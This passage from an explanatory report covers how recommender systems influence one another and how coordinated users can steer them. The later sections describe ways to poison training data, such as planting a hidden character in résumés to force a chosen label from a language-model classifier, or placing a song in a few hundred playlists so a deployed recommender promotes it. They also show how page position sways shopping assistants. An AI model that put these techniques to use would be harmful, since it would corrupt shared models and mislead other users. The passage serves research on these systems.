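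These experiments also measure the effect that matters to someone deciding whether to turn off her own algorithm, which is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), because everyone else will keep theirs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept this for decisions such as taking a break from social media. The voting experiment shows that researchers can detect some spillovers while randomising individuals, if they also measure what happens to the participants' friends.

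A government or company considering a change for everyone needs to know Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). Researchers can get closer to this difference by giving the same feed to a whole community, such as a town, a Reddit forum or a cluster of friends. Technology companies have long tested their products on clusters of connected users, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, but the academic collaborations with Meta randomised individuals. A British experiment described in *Opinion dynamics* shows why the group can matter. Participants discussed immigration policy over Zoom. Those in like-minded groups became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, while those in mixed groups became less hostile.

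As with clustered A/B tests, the main drawback is lower precision. Suppose researchers change the feed in 50 countries and leave it unchanged in 50 others, and the opinions of any two people in the same country have a correlation of 0.02. By the earlier variance formula, a country's average has a standard deviation of about √0.02, or 0.14, however many of its residents take part. The standard error of the comparison is 0.14 × √(2/50), or 0.028 standard deviations of opinion, which is as large as the effect that Stray and colleagues found. With 50,000 individually randomised people in each group, it would be about 0.006. Surveys before and after the change would reduce the error in both designs.

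The country design is still precise enough to test what the critics expect. If spillovers multiplied the effect of 0.027 as much as they did in the voting experiment, the total would be about 0.15, more than five times the standard error. A result near zero would be good evidence against such large spillovers, at least for the period of the experiment.

Even when researchers treat whole communities, spillovers can cross borders, as they did in the country experiment described earlier. If only one town gets a new feed, national politicians and newspapers have little reason to change what they post, so researchers need to treat whole countries to observe that response. Hysteresis is also a problem, because a country whose residents have used an algorithm for ten years may not return to its earlier state when the algorithm changes. Studying this would require experiments that last for years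 or include people who have not used the platform before.

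## How applications affect one another's recommendations

Most people who use one recommender also use several others, and a change in one application can affect what the others recommend. A company that owns two applications may train a single model on data from both. Users move between rival services, creators post the same video on several platforms, and an AI assistant may pick products for millions of people on many sites.

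### One model for several products

Suppose Ana watches baking videos in one app and clicks on an advertisement for flour in another app from the same company. If the company trains a separate model for each app, the advertisement's vector reflects only what people do in the second app. If it trains one model on the records from both apps, the advertisement's vector can move towards those of the baking videos. Ben, who also watches the videos, may then see the advertisement the first time he opens the second app.

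*RankGraph* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Meta built that places users, posts and advertisements from several products in one graph, a network of points joined by links. A link might record that a user clicked on an advertisement. A graph neural network then computes each point's vector partly from the vectors of the points linked to it.

In the simplest version, each new vector is halfway between the point's old vector and the average of its neighbours. If the flour advertisement starts at (0, 0) and ten cooking fans, each with the vector (1, 0), have clicked on it, it moves to (0.5, 0). If a newcomer with no history then clicks on it, her vector moves from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0), and she starts to get recipes. The company knew that the first ten people liked cooking only because of the video app.

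In live A/B tests, RankGraph raised clicks by 0.92% and conversions, such as purchases, by 2.82%. *Learning Universal User Representations Leveraging Cross-domain User Intent at Snapchat* (2025) reports a similar gain from pooling behaviour across different parts of a single app. One use of the pooled model raised the rate at which people opened Stories by 2.78%. *LFM4Ads* (2025) describes a model for the Chinese app Weixin that trains on both content and advertising, so what people read can affect which advertisements they see.

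Because products differ, a shared model usually needs some adjustment for each. *Progressive Alignment of Recommender Foundation Model through Multi-Phase Post-Training* (2026) presents one way to do this. A large pretrained model turns the user's history into a series of vectors, which the system combines in a weighted average. A small module specific to one part of the service produces a second vector from local information, and the system joins the two vectors end to end. The large model supplies most of the information, so if new training data change it, the change can reach every part of the service that uses it.

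The measured gains at Meta and Snapchat show how much recommendations improved, but not how much one product's users changed what another's users saw. A better network might have raised clicks even with data from only one product. A company could separate the two causes by training the same network with and without the other products' records and comparing the results.

### When users choose between services

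Rival companies rarely share their logs, but each affects the other's training data by attracting some users and not others. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, model what happens when groups of users spend more time on the services that predict their tastes best, and each service retrains on the users it has. They add up the prediction errors that everyone experiences:

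total error = Σ over groups i, Σ over services j, of βᵢ · αᵢⱼ · Rᵢ(θⱼ)

Here βᵢ is group i's share of the population, αᵢⱼ is the fraction of its time it spends on service j, and Rᵢ(θⱼ) is its average error under that service's model. The total falls when a group shifts towards a better service, and it falls or stays the same when a service retrains. The process therefore moves towards a point where no small change would reduce the total error.

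In a simple example, two services share two equally large groups of users, cooking fans and music fans. Each service chooses a single number for all its users. The ideal number is 0 for cooking fans and 1 for music fans, and the error is the squared distance from the ideal. At first, service A has 55% of the cooking fans' time and 45% of the music fans', and B has the rest. A's best number is 0.45 and B's is 0.55, so A is slightly better for cooking fans.

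In each round, each group multiplies the time it spends on each service by e to the power of minus that service's error, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A has 57% of the cooking fans' time after one round, 81% after five and 99.7% after ten. The music fans move to B at the same rate, so the two services end up specialising even though neither company set out to.

Dean and colleagues prove that in a stable outcome, each group normally uses only one service. A group can stay split between services only if each of them is already ideal for it. Services therefore specialise when one model cannot suit everybody. A modern recommender has many parameters and treats users individually, which should weaken this tendency.

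The starting point also matters. Suppose three groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population, and their ideal numbers are 0, 1 and 5. Two services can settle in either of these positions:

| First service | Second service | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| First two groups, with the number 0.5 | Third group, with the number 5 | 0.23 |
| First group, with the number 0 | Second and third groups, with the number 1.73 | 1.31 |

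The total error is almost six times as large in the second row, but no group there would gain by switching. The second group is 0.73 away from its service's number and would be 1 away from the other's. If the whole second group moved and both services retrained, everyone except the first group would be better off. One person who moved alone would barely change either service's number, because her β is tiny.

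Dean and colleagues show that if a service splits into two identical ones, a small difference that then arises between them is enough to start further specialisation and reduce the total prediction error, unless the original service was already ideal for all its users. In their simulations with 50 groups, total error fell as the number of services grew, although some groups ended up with worse predictions.

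People also stay with services out of habit. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, assume that a user picks her favourite service with probability τ, whatever its quality, and otherwise picks the one that predicts her tastes best. They prove that when τ is at least one half, a service can end up with a model that fits its own users perfectly but is arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even when one good model for everybody exists. In this situation, which they call the overspecialisation trap, the service can't learn about people who never use it, and those people have no reason to try it while its predictions for them are poor.

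This is compatible with the more favourable result from 2022, because the two papers count different errors. Dean and colleagues count the errors people experience on the services they use, while Narang and colleagues also count those people would experience on a service they avoid. Users may be well served where they are and still have little real choice, because each rival service has learned only from its own users.

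A service could escape the trap by studying its rivals' recommendations, for instance through an account on a competitor's app. Narang and colleagues call this probing. They tested it with ratings from 69,474 MovieLens users and five simulated services. When one service added its rivals' predictions to its training data, its average squared error for the whole population fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. In another test, which used census data to predict employment, 50 probes were enough to reach about 78% accuracy. Through probing, the habits of one company's users would also influence another company's model, even if neither company shared its logs.

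The ratings and census records in these tests came from real people, but the researchers simulated which service each person chose. In the MovieLens test, they assigned each person a favourite service by grouping people with similar tastes, which built in some of the separation between audiences. The theory explains how specialisation could arise, but we do not know how much this process contributes to the difference between, say, TikTok's and YouTube's recommendations.

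### TikTok's American users

A government can change whose data a model learns from much faster than users can by switching apps. In 2024, the US Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American operations or face a ban. A new joint venture, in which ByteDance kept 19.9%, took over those operations in January 2026. In its launch statement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture promised to "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on American users' data.

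Fortune (2026) described this as retraining on American data only, but the venture's statement did not include the word "only". The difference matters because a model trained on data from the whole world and then on extra American data could still contain many patterns from elsewhere.

Later statements don't settle when the retraining happened. In early February, a TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed since the new investors arrived, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). On March 6, the venture's general counsel wrote in a letter to the White House that the venture was retraining the algorithm on American data. In July, lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quoted the letter in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), which explains why federal employees could use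 the app on work devices. They wrote in their summary that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but the letter described work in progress.

In May, the US senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to the venture to ask whether it would retrain all or only parts of the recommendation system, whether it would use people's behaviour or just their profiles, and when the new models would reach users. He also asked what ByteDance still controlled, since it licenses the algorithm to the venture.

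The public record contains a promise to retrain on American data and a company statement that the work had begun. It is not publicly known which models the venture retrained, whether it started from ByteDance's learned parameters, whether foreign users' behaviour still counts, or when any retrained model went live. The effect on recommendations is also unknown, because neither the venture's statements nor the Justice Department's opinion includes a measurement of it.

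Researchers did examine a different question, whether TikTok suppressed political videos around the time of the takeover. According to NHPR, eight academics analysed more than 100,000 videos, comparing posts on subjects such as immigration raids with posts on recipes and the Oscars. Views of all these subjects fell to almost nothing around a data centre outage and then began to recover. This is good evidence against a broad ban on political videos in those weeks, but it doesn't measure the retraining. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the academics, said that outsiders could detect a massive change, but subtle ones were nearly impossible to detect without more data.

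If the venture did drop foreign data, the effect should be largest for videos that are popular abroad but have few American viewers. Suppose 90 cooking fans in Poland and five in the United States have watched the pickling video from the earlier example. By the earlier formula, its cooking number is 95/105, or 0.90. If the American model learns only from Americans, the number falls to 5/15, or 0.33, and the video may disappear from American feeds. With 9,000 American viewers, the number would be above 0.99 either way. The effect would appear gradually if the new model started from the old one's parameters.

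The dispute may also have changed who uses TikTok. Accusations of censorship spread on X, and many people downloaded alternative apps. If the people who left TikTok had different tastes from those who stayed, the model would have started learning from a different population, even if its code hadn't changed.

### Creators who post everywhere

The TikTok venture promised that American creators could still find an audience abroad. American and foreign users can therefore share a catalogue of videos even if they no longer share a recommendation model. The catalogues of rival platforms also overlap when creators post the same material on each.

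Creators have to consider what the recommender will promote when they decide what to make. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models this as a competition. Each creator chooses a vector for her item, and the recommender shows each user the item with the highest predicted score for that user. A creator earns one unit for each user who is shown her item, minus a cost equal to the length of the vector raised to a power β. A longer vector represents higher quality, and β determines how steeply the cost of quality rises.

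Suppose half the users like only cooking and half like only music. A video that scores q with both groups needs the vector (q, q), whose length is √2 · q. Two specialised videos, (q, 0) and (0, q), each have length q. The costs are:

- one video for everybody: 2^(β/2) · q^β
- two specialised videos: 2 · q^β

The single video costs less if β is less than 2. At β = 1.5, it costs 1.68q^β, so creators do best by making videos of singing chefs, which appeal to both groups. At β = 3, it costs 2.83q^β, so they do better by specialising. Creators thus respond to the average of all users' tastes when improving quality adds little to the cost, and to separate groups when it adds a lot.

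The model has only one platform, but an extension shows how cross-posting connects several. Suppose a creator posts the same videos on two platforms. She gets 75% of her views on platform A, where the ideal length is 60 seconds, and 25% on platform B, where it is 20 seconds. If her losses grow with the square of the distance from each ideal, her best single length is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 seconds. If platform A then changes its ranking and the ideal there rises to 100 seconds, her best length becomes 80 seconds. Users of B then get much longer videos, although neither they nor B's engineers have changed anything.

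Cross-posting is common enough for this to matter. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that, according to an internal Meta document, nearly a third of the videos on Instagram's Reels had a watermark or border showing that they came from another platform, usually TikTok. The count would have missed copies without such marks. It indicates how much material the platforms shared at that time, but not whether creators had tailored it to TikTok's algorithm. The idea that they do so still rests mostly on models like the one above.

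### Assistants that choose for many people

AI assistants can now browse shops and buy things for their users, so creators may soon have to appeal to software as well as to viewers. If millions of people let assistants built on the same language model choose for them, the model's tendencies can affect all their purchases and, unlike individual quirks, do not average out.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports experiments in a simulated shop, where assistants based on different models chose among the same products. Market shares among fitness watches and among staplers depended on the model. A product's position on the page also had a large effect, and the favoured position varied between models. When Google replaced a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the favoured row changed from the bottom to the top.

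Suppose 100 million people choose between two watches, and ten million of them use assistants built on one model. If an update makes those assistants 20 percentage points more likely to pick the first watch, its market share rises by two points. Two million people switching to that watch would have the same effect. The rise is 400 times the standard error for 100 million independent choices. If the ten million people were divided equally among ten unrelated models, and updates shifted each model 20 points in a random direction, the typical change in market share would be about 0.6 points.

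Sellers can take advantage of these common habits. In the same experiments, an AI system rewrote a product's description after studying competitors' sales. One rewrite raised the product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping assistant, but market share rose significantly in only a quarter of the experiments.

Position could matter even more to whoever arranges the page. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models an assistant that gives each product the score

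U = 0.15 · quality − 0.30 · price + B

where B includes a bonus for position. The bonus can reach 1.30, while differences in quality and price typically move the score by only about 0.15. A product in the best position therefore wins almost regardless of its merits, and a shop could direct all such assistants to the same product by moving it to the top. The researchers based these numbers on earlier experiments with language models, but the market itself is simulated.

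Companies have released much stronger models since these experiments, and a bias that reversed after one update is a poor guide to how assistants behave today. But even an assistant with no bias could make users' choices more alike. If it correctly identifies the best cheap stapler, everyone who asks for a cheap stapler gets that one. Choices would remain more varied if users gave detailed instructions or the assistants considered each user's history.

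These choices could also affect what is recommended to people who don't use an assistant. A shop's recommender might treat two million purchases of the same watch as evidence of a widely shared taste and recommend the watch to people who resemble the buyers. This effect is a prediction, because the shopping experiments measured what assistants bought, not what a recommender learned from the purchases.

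### What European law separates

Article 5(2) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act (2022) limits how the largest technology companies combine data from different services. It applies to companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and ByteDance. A gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine her personal data from a designated service, such as a social network, with her data from its other services, or to use data from one service in another. In April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had made users either pay or agree to such combinations for personalised advertising.

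The rule affects systems like RankGraph. If Ana refuses consent, Meta may not use what she does on Facebook to choose her recommendations on Instagram. But Meta can still train the shared model on data from users who consent, which shows how tastes on the two services are related. If 40 million of 100 million users consent, the company has far more joined records than it needs to learn that people who watch baking videos click on advertisements for flour. When Ana watches a baking video on Instagram, the model can apply that pattern to her without using her Facebook data.

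The other connections between applications do not depend on one company joining a person's records:

| Connection | What has evidence from real systems or experiments | What rests on models or inference | Effect of Article 5(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for several products | Recommendations improve | How much one product's users change another's feeds | Separates the records of users who refuse |
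| Users who choose between services | People do switch apps | Services specialise as a result | None directly |
| Creators who cross-post | Platforms share much of their material | Creators adapt it to combined demand | None |
| Assistants built on one model | Common biases in a simulated shop | Effects on whole markets and on recommenders | None on the common biases |

A gatekeeper would need a user's consent for its own assistant to use their data from its social network or search engine. But assistants can make similar choices without any personal data, because they share a language model.

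The rule may indirectly affect how users choose between services. When a gatekeeper launches a new app, it can normally use people's histories from its older apps to give them good recommendations from the first day. A rival without those histories has to learn each new user's tastes from scratch. If many users refuse to let the gatekeeper combine their data, the gatekeeper loses part of that head start, and more of them may find the rival's recommendations suit them just as well.

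## What coordinated users can achieve

If one user refuses to let a company combine her data, the company can still learn the same patterns from everyone who consents. Users can have much more effect if they agree on a plan. Researchers use the term "collective" for a group whose members change their behaviour together to change what the system learns. Their choices all shift the training data in the same direction, so the effects add up instead of cancelling out.

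### A shared strategy in the training data

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, model a collective as a share α of the population whose members all change their data by the same rule. Everyone else behaves as usual, so the company trains its system on the mixture

αP* + (1 − α)P₀

Here P* is the distribution of the members' data after the change, and P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data. Success, S(α), is the probability that the trained system does what the collective wants in a given case. The critical mass is the smallest share α at which some strategy reaches a chosen level of success, such as 90%.

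Coordinated users might try to plant a signal by putting the same unusual mark in their data and pairing it with the same outcome, so that the system learns to predict this outcome whenever the mark appears. On a video service, for example, creators might add a watermark invisible to viewers and try to make the system associate it with high quality.

Suppose a system learns from 100 million records whether videos are good or ordinary, and always predicts the more common label among similar records. A particular watermark appears in 1,000 records, all labelled "ordinary". If 1,001 other people each add the watermark to their record and change its label to "good", the system will predict that any video with the watermark is good. The group only has to outnumber the people whose watermarked records are labelled "ordinary". If half of everyone else's videos had the watermark and were labelled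 "ordinary", the group would have to include more than a third of the population.

It takes about 5,000 people acting together to move the average click rate of 100 million users by as much as chance does. A group that plants a rare watermark in its data can be smaller because hardly any other data contain it, whereas the average includes everyone's clicks.

A signal may also take many forms, some of which few members use. For a system that always predicts the most likely outcome, Hardt and colleagues prove that

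S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · Δ

The share of ordinary data that already contains the signal is ξ. When the signal appears in ordinary data, another outcome may be more likely than the one the collective wants, and Δ is the largest such difference in probability. In the worst case, where Δ is 1, the formula guarantees 90% success to collectives of these sizes:

| Share of ordinary data with the signal | Size of collective, as a share of the population |
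|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% |

A smaller collective may also succeed, as the 1,001 people with a single watermark did.

Opposing a common pattern usually takes far more people. Suppose a collective wants the system to ignore the length of a video, and let τ be the average amount by which knowing the length changes the probabilities the system would predict. The share that guarantees a success rate of S* is

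τ/(½(1 − S*) + τ)

For 90% success, the formula gives a group size of two thirds of the population if τ is 10 percentage points, and 2% if τ is a tenth of a point. The members also need to know what the system would predict without using the length, which they can estimate by pooling their data.

If the loss is bowl-shaped, a collective can hold the model at parameters it chooses by cancelling the average gradient from everyone else's data there. That gradient is small when those parameters already fit ordinary data fairly well, so a small collective can more easily make the system do something slightly unusual than reverse what the system has learned from most people.

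Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a language model to tag each résumé with up to ten skills. In its résumés, the collective inserted an unusual dash after every 20 words and changed the skill label to one it had chosen. When the researchers put the dash into résumés the model had not seen, the model consistently assigned them the chosen skill, even if the collective had altered fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés.

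When members could change only the text, they needed to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of all résumés. Even then, they could not reliably make the chosen skill the model's top prediction. In both versions, longer training made the collective more successful, so a company that fits its model more closely to its data may also make the model easier for a collective to influence.

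These results concern a classifier, not a recommender. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that the theory covers the system's predictions but not what members gain from them, such as money. A freelancer whose résumé gets the right tag may still not get the job.

### One song in a few hundred playlists

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested whether a small group of fans could promote a new song. They used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to suggest songs for continuing a playlist, and trained it on playlists that American Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017. Each simulated fan added the same song to one playlist, choosing only where to put it and changing nothing else.

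One strategy is to put the new song straight after the rarest song in each playlist. If a rare song appears in only four playlists and a fan who owns one of them puts the new song after it, the new song follows the rare one in a quarter of the playlists that contain it. Her one addition would hardly count if she put it after a hit that appears in 40,000 playlists. This strategy works well for small groups because close to half of the tracks in the data appear only once.

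The other strategy is to put the new song just before a popular one. The songs that come before a particular hit tend to be similar, so the fans' additions reinforce one another. A larger group can do this for several hits at once.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured amplification, which is the share of test playlists that get the song as a recommendation, divided by the share of training playlists that fans added it to. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

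| Share of playlists with the added song | After the rarest song | At a random position | At the same position in every playlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 | At most 0.02 |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 | At most 0.07 |

Position matters so much because the model recommends only a fixed number of songs. A song that ranks just below the cut-off for thousands of playlists gets no recommendations, so it does better with strong support in a few contexts than with weak support in many. Targeting popular songs started to work at about 0.1% of playlists and reached an amplification of about 10 at 2%, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary song that appears equally often.

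At best, the rare-song strategy reached an amplification of about 25, which gave the song 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with the same number of appearances in the training data. The paper's summary gives this result for collectives with less than 0.01% of the training data, and its introduction mentions as few as 60 playlists, but the detailed results link it to 0.025%, or about 250 playlists. The group is tiny in either case, but with 0.025% of playlists and an amplification of 25, the model recommends the song for only about 0.6% of playlists.

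Fans also need to know which songs are rare on the whole service, not just in their own playlists. The researchers used play counts that Spotify displayed in 2024 to estimate popularity in the much older playlists. Using these estimates, a collective with 1% of playlists achieved more than 85% of the amplification it would have had with full information, and one with 0.1% achieved about half.

Every new recommendation of the song displaces another song. The displaced songs ranged from obscure to very popular, and no other song's recommendations changed nearly as much as the promoted song's. The model's accuracy fell only slightly. Even for collectives with more than 3% of playlists, the loss was no greater than if less than 15% of the promoted song's recommendations had replaced a song that suited the playlist. The fans' own recommendations stayed as accurate as before.

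This is strong evidence that placement can influence a real recommender model, but the test covered only one round of training. On a live service, listeners might skip the song, and the next version of the model would learn from that. Other fan groups might also copy the strategy and compete for the same places.

### Helping people with unusual tastes

A collective can also act to help people outside it. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata study users with mainstream tastes who deliberately engage with a niche item so that the system recommends it to the people who like it. The system they model drops weak patterns, as the low-rank models described earlier do.

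Suppose 100 people finish a cooking video, and four others finish only an accordion video. In a simple case like this, a pattern's strength (its singular value) is the square root of the number of finished views, so cooking has a strength of 10 and the accordion 2. If the system ignores patterns weaker than 2.5, it recommends the cooking video to everyone. Now suppose some of the cooking fans watch half of the accordion video, which the system records as 0.5.

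| Cooking fans who take part | Strength of the second pattern | What accordion fans are shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | Cooking |
| 20 | 2.8 | Accordion |
| 50 | 3.1 | Accordion |
| 80 | 2.6 | Accordion |
| 100 | 1.8 | Cooking |

More participants help at first, but the plan fails if everyone takes part. The two videos then have almost the same audience, and the system treats the accordion video as a less popular version of the cooking video.

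Fedorova and her co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, a collective can help the niche users without making anyone's recommendations worse. The extra engagement must make the niche pattern strong enough for the system to keep, without blurring the difference between the two groups. Each member must also engage less with the niche item than with her own favourite, or the system may start recommending the niche item to her. The researchers give an algorithm for choosing how much to engage, but to use it, users would have to estimate several facts about the system and its audience.

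The company can benefit from such a protest. If it wants accurate recommendations, it gains because four more people see what they like. If it wants engagement, it gains from the protest itself, because with 50 participants, total engagement in the example rises from 104 to 129. This assumes that the cooking fans watch the accordion video on top of their usual viewing. If they watch it instead of something else, the total may not rise.

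The researchers also ran a simulation with data from Goodreads, a website where readers keep virtual shelves of books. They trained a small language model on 85,238 users' records to pick two of four young-adult books for each person. For the collective, they chose 80% of the users whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. Each member added one of ten little-known books to her shelf, along with earlier work by one, three or seven of the target authors.

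In 149 cases, a reader had shelved a target book and the alternatives included books by popular authors. Without the collective, the model recommended the target book in 47 of these cases. When members of the collective added earlier work by just one target author, the model recommended it in 145. Adding more did not help further. The share of users who got at least one correct recommendation fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

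Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of the readers of popular books. The researchers expect smaller groups to succeed too, but did not test any. Choosing two books from four is also much easier than choosing from a whole catalogue, so the improvement on a real service could be much smaller.

### Campaigns on real platforms

These experiments simulated collectives by altering data, but people do organise similar campaigns. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* was inspired by TikTok users who encouraged one another to engage with books by marginalised authors. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 news report about Taylor Swift fans who shared tips on making the old recording of her album *Fearless* disappear when she released a new one. Hardt and colleagues mention social media users who shared screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, to avoid boosting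 the posts' ranking.

These cases show that people coordinate and have ideas about how the algorithms work, but not how much the campaigns changed any shared model. A campaign for a book may also bring press coverage and new readers, who would raise its sales even if the recommender's model stayed the same.

Some people also act alone to try to influence other users' feeds. Fedorova and her co-authors surveyed 100 American users of recommendation platforms in May 2025. Twenty had engaged with something to make it appear in other people's recommendations, 20 had avoided something so that others would see less of it, and 32 had done at least one of the two. Most of those who engaged wanted to support particular creators or causes, while those who avoided items often mentioned politics or harmful content. The survey is too small to give a reliable percentage for the population, and it did not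 measure whether these efforts worked.

The mixture formula gives the same result for 5,000 people with one account each as for one person with 5,000 fake accounts. Attackers have long used fake profiles and ratings to promote products, often making recommendations worse for everyone else. The fans in Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's paper, by contrast, are real users who keep playlists they want to listen to and add only one song.

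The difference is not always clear. A real reader who shelves a book she has no interest in also misleads the system about her tastes. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person with many playlists could use their strategies for private gain, and that a famous artist's fans could use them to increase the artist's lead. The strategies help anyone who controls enough data, including people they were not meant for.

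### Mistakes and rival plans

Members also have to carry out the plan correctly. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who misunderstood the instructions. Some used the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places, and in some tests they also chose a random label. When the collective made up 0.5% of the training résumés, or about 100 people, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as more members got both the character and the label wrong. Success fell much less when the mistakes were only in the text.

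A large but careless group can do worse than a small and careful one:

| | Smaller collective | Larger collective |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all résumés | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Members who make mistakes | 10% | 40% |
| Members who follow the plan | 45 | 60 |
| Members who do not | 5 | 40 |

The smaller collective succeeded more, even though fewer of its members followed the plan. In the larger group, 40 members mistakenly paired similar-looking text with random labels, which weakened the association the rest were trying to create. Karan and colleagues compare this with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that small, homogeneous groups are often better at managing shared resources. An organiser may therefore achieve more by explaining the plan clearly than by recruiting more people.

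Rival collectives can interfere with each other in the same way. In the model of Karan and colleagues, a second group lowers the success that the first can be sure of by

(α₂/α₁) · ξ₂ · Δ₂

Here α₁ and α₂ are the sizes of the two groups, ξ₂ is the share of the second group's data that contains the first group's signal, and Δ₂ is how strongly those data favour another outcome. If two equally large groups use the same signal for opposite purposes, all three factors are 1 and neither group is guaranteed to succeed. If their signals do not overlap, ξ₂ is 0 and the formula predicts no conflict. But in an earlier experiment, two groups with different characters and different targets could still make each other fail, perhaps because the characters looked similar to the model.

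Groups can also support one another. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to any number of groups and accounts for the combined size of groups that want the same outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) measures the conflict between groups from samples of their data, so organisers willing to share data could check for conflicts before they start.

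### Larger platforms and stricter privacy

As a platform grows, each user's effect becomes harder to detect, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) argue in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that the platform may become more vulnerable to collectives. A collective with the same share of users has more members on a larger platform, and if they pool their data, they can estimate more accurately what other users do and which strategy will work.

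A collective that makes up 0.1% of users has 1,000 members on a service with a million users and 100,000 on one with 100 million. By a standard formula, the error in an estimated proportion is below about 3.9 percentage points for the smaller group and about 0.39 points for the larger, with 95% confidence. The larger group can therefore predict much better, before anyone takes a risk, whether its plan will succeed.

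The researchers tested this idea on artificial product-review data. They compared collectives by their share of users and did not model how hard it is to recruit members. Organising 100,000 people is much harder than organising 1,000, so the advantage matters most for groups that already have many members, such as the fans of a famous singer.

Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect a model, makes collective action harder. Solanki and colleagues trained classifiers with different levels of protection on images, résumés and bank customers' records. In every dataset, stronger protection increased the critical mass a collective needed to succeed.

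Even strong protection for individuals does little to protect against a large group. The limit grows in proportion to the number of people, as it does with the number of one listener's plays, so an ε of 1 for one person becomes 1,000 for a group of a thousand, which is practically no limit. In the experiments, adding enough noise to stop a collective also made the company's own model much less accurate.

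Collectives may also want some privacy, because a company that can identify who took part in a protest might punish them. A privacy guarantee could therefore make others more willing to join. Solanki and colleagues warn that companies could use privacy as a pretext for weakening collectives, but they found no evidence that any company has done so.

### Why coordination is hard

Even if a plan would work, people may prefer to let others carry it out. Hardt and colleagues describe this free riding with a simple model. Joining costs each member c, and a successful collective gives her a benefit of S(α). Someone who stays out pays nothing and still gets a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if

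S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If c is 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, people will join once the collective's success exceeds 50%. Above that threshold the collective can sustain itself, but an organiser may first have to pay or persuade enough people to reach it. If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, the threshold is 200%, which no collective can reach.

A shared model makes this problem worse because, if a campaign improves recommendations for accordion fans, those who did nothing benefit as much as those who took part. In the theoretical model, one more participant also doesn't affect the campaign's success, which is a reasonable assumption when one user's choices are noise. In practice, fans may enjoy taking part, and adding a song to a playlist takes only a few seconds. This kind of campaign is probably easier to organise than one that asks people to give up something they value.

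Withholding data is harder still because other people's data can reveal much of the same information. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2022) calls this effect a data externality, meaning that one person's decision to share data affects other people's privacy.

Suppose a company wants to estimate the same trait for Ana and Ben, and the correlation between their traits is 0.9. If Ana shares her data, the company's uncertainty about Ben's trait, measured by the variance, falls by 0.9², or 81%. Sharing his own data would remove only the remaining 19%. If keeping his trait entirely private is worth $10 to him, he will now sell his data for anything above $1.90. The same is true of Ana if she expects Ben to sell.

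If both refused, each would keep privacy worth $10. But the company can offer Ana slightly more than $10, then buy Ben's data for slightly more than $1.90. If each person's information is worth $8 to the company, it pays about $12 for information worth $16, while Ana and Ben together lose privacy worth $20. Ben gets less than a fifth of what he loses, but refusing the offer would leave him worse off. On a large service, where he resembles millions of other users, his refusal would protect little unless he persuaded a great many people to refuse too.

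Leaving a platform poses a similar problem, because people who leave alone miss what their friends are doing. Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2023) measured this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an experiment with American college students. They asked how much money students would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs, and how students valued having everyone deactivate, including themselves.

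| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would want for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

The second row suggests that many students use the platforms mainly because others do, and would prefer that nobody used them. The first row alone would give the impression that the platforms make students considerably better off. The amounts may not apply to other people or to leaving for good, because the participants were students and the question was about four weeks without an app. The experiment was also about leaving a platform, not changing its recommendations.

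An organiser could ask people to sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed. A student who wants to leave TikTok with her friends could then sign without the risk of leaving alone. People would still be tempted to free ride, since someone who expects the pledge to succeed without her can refuse to sign.
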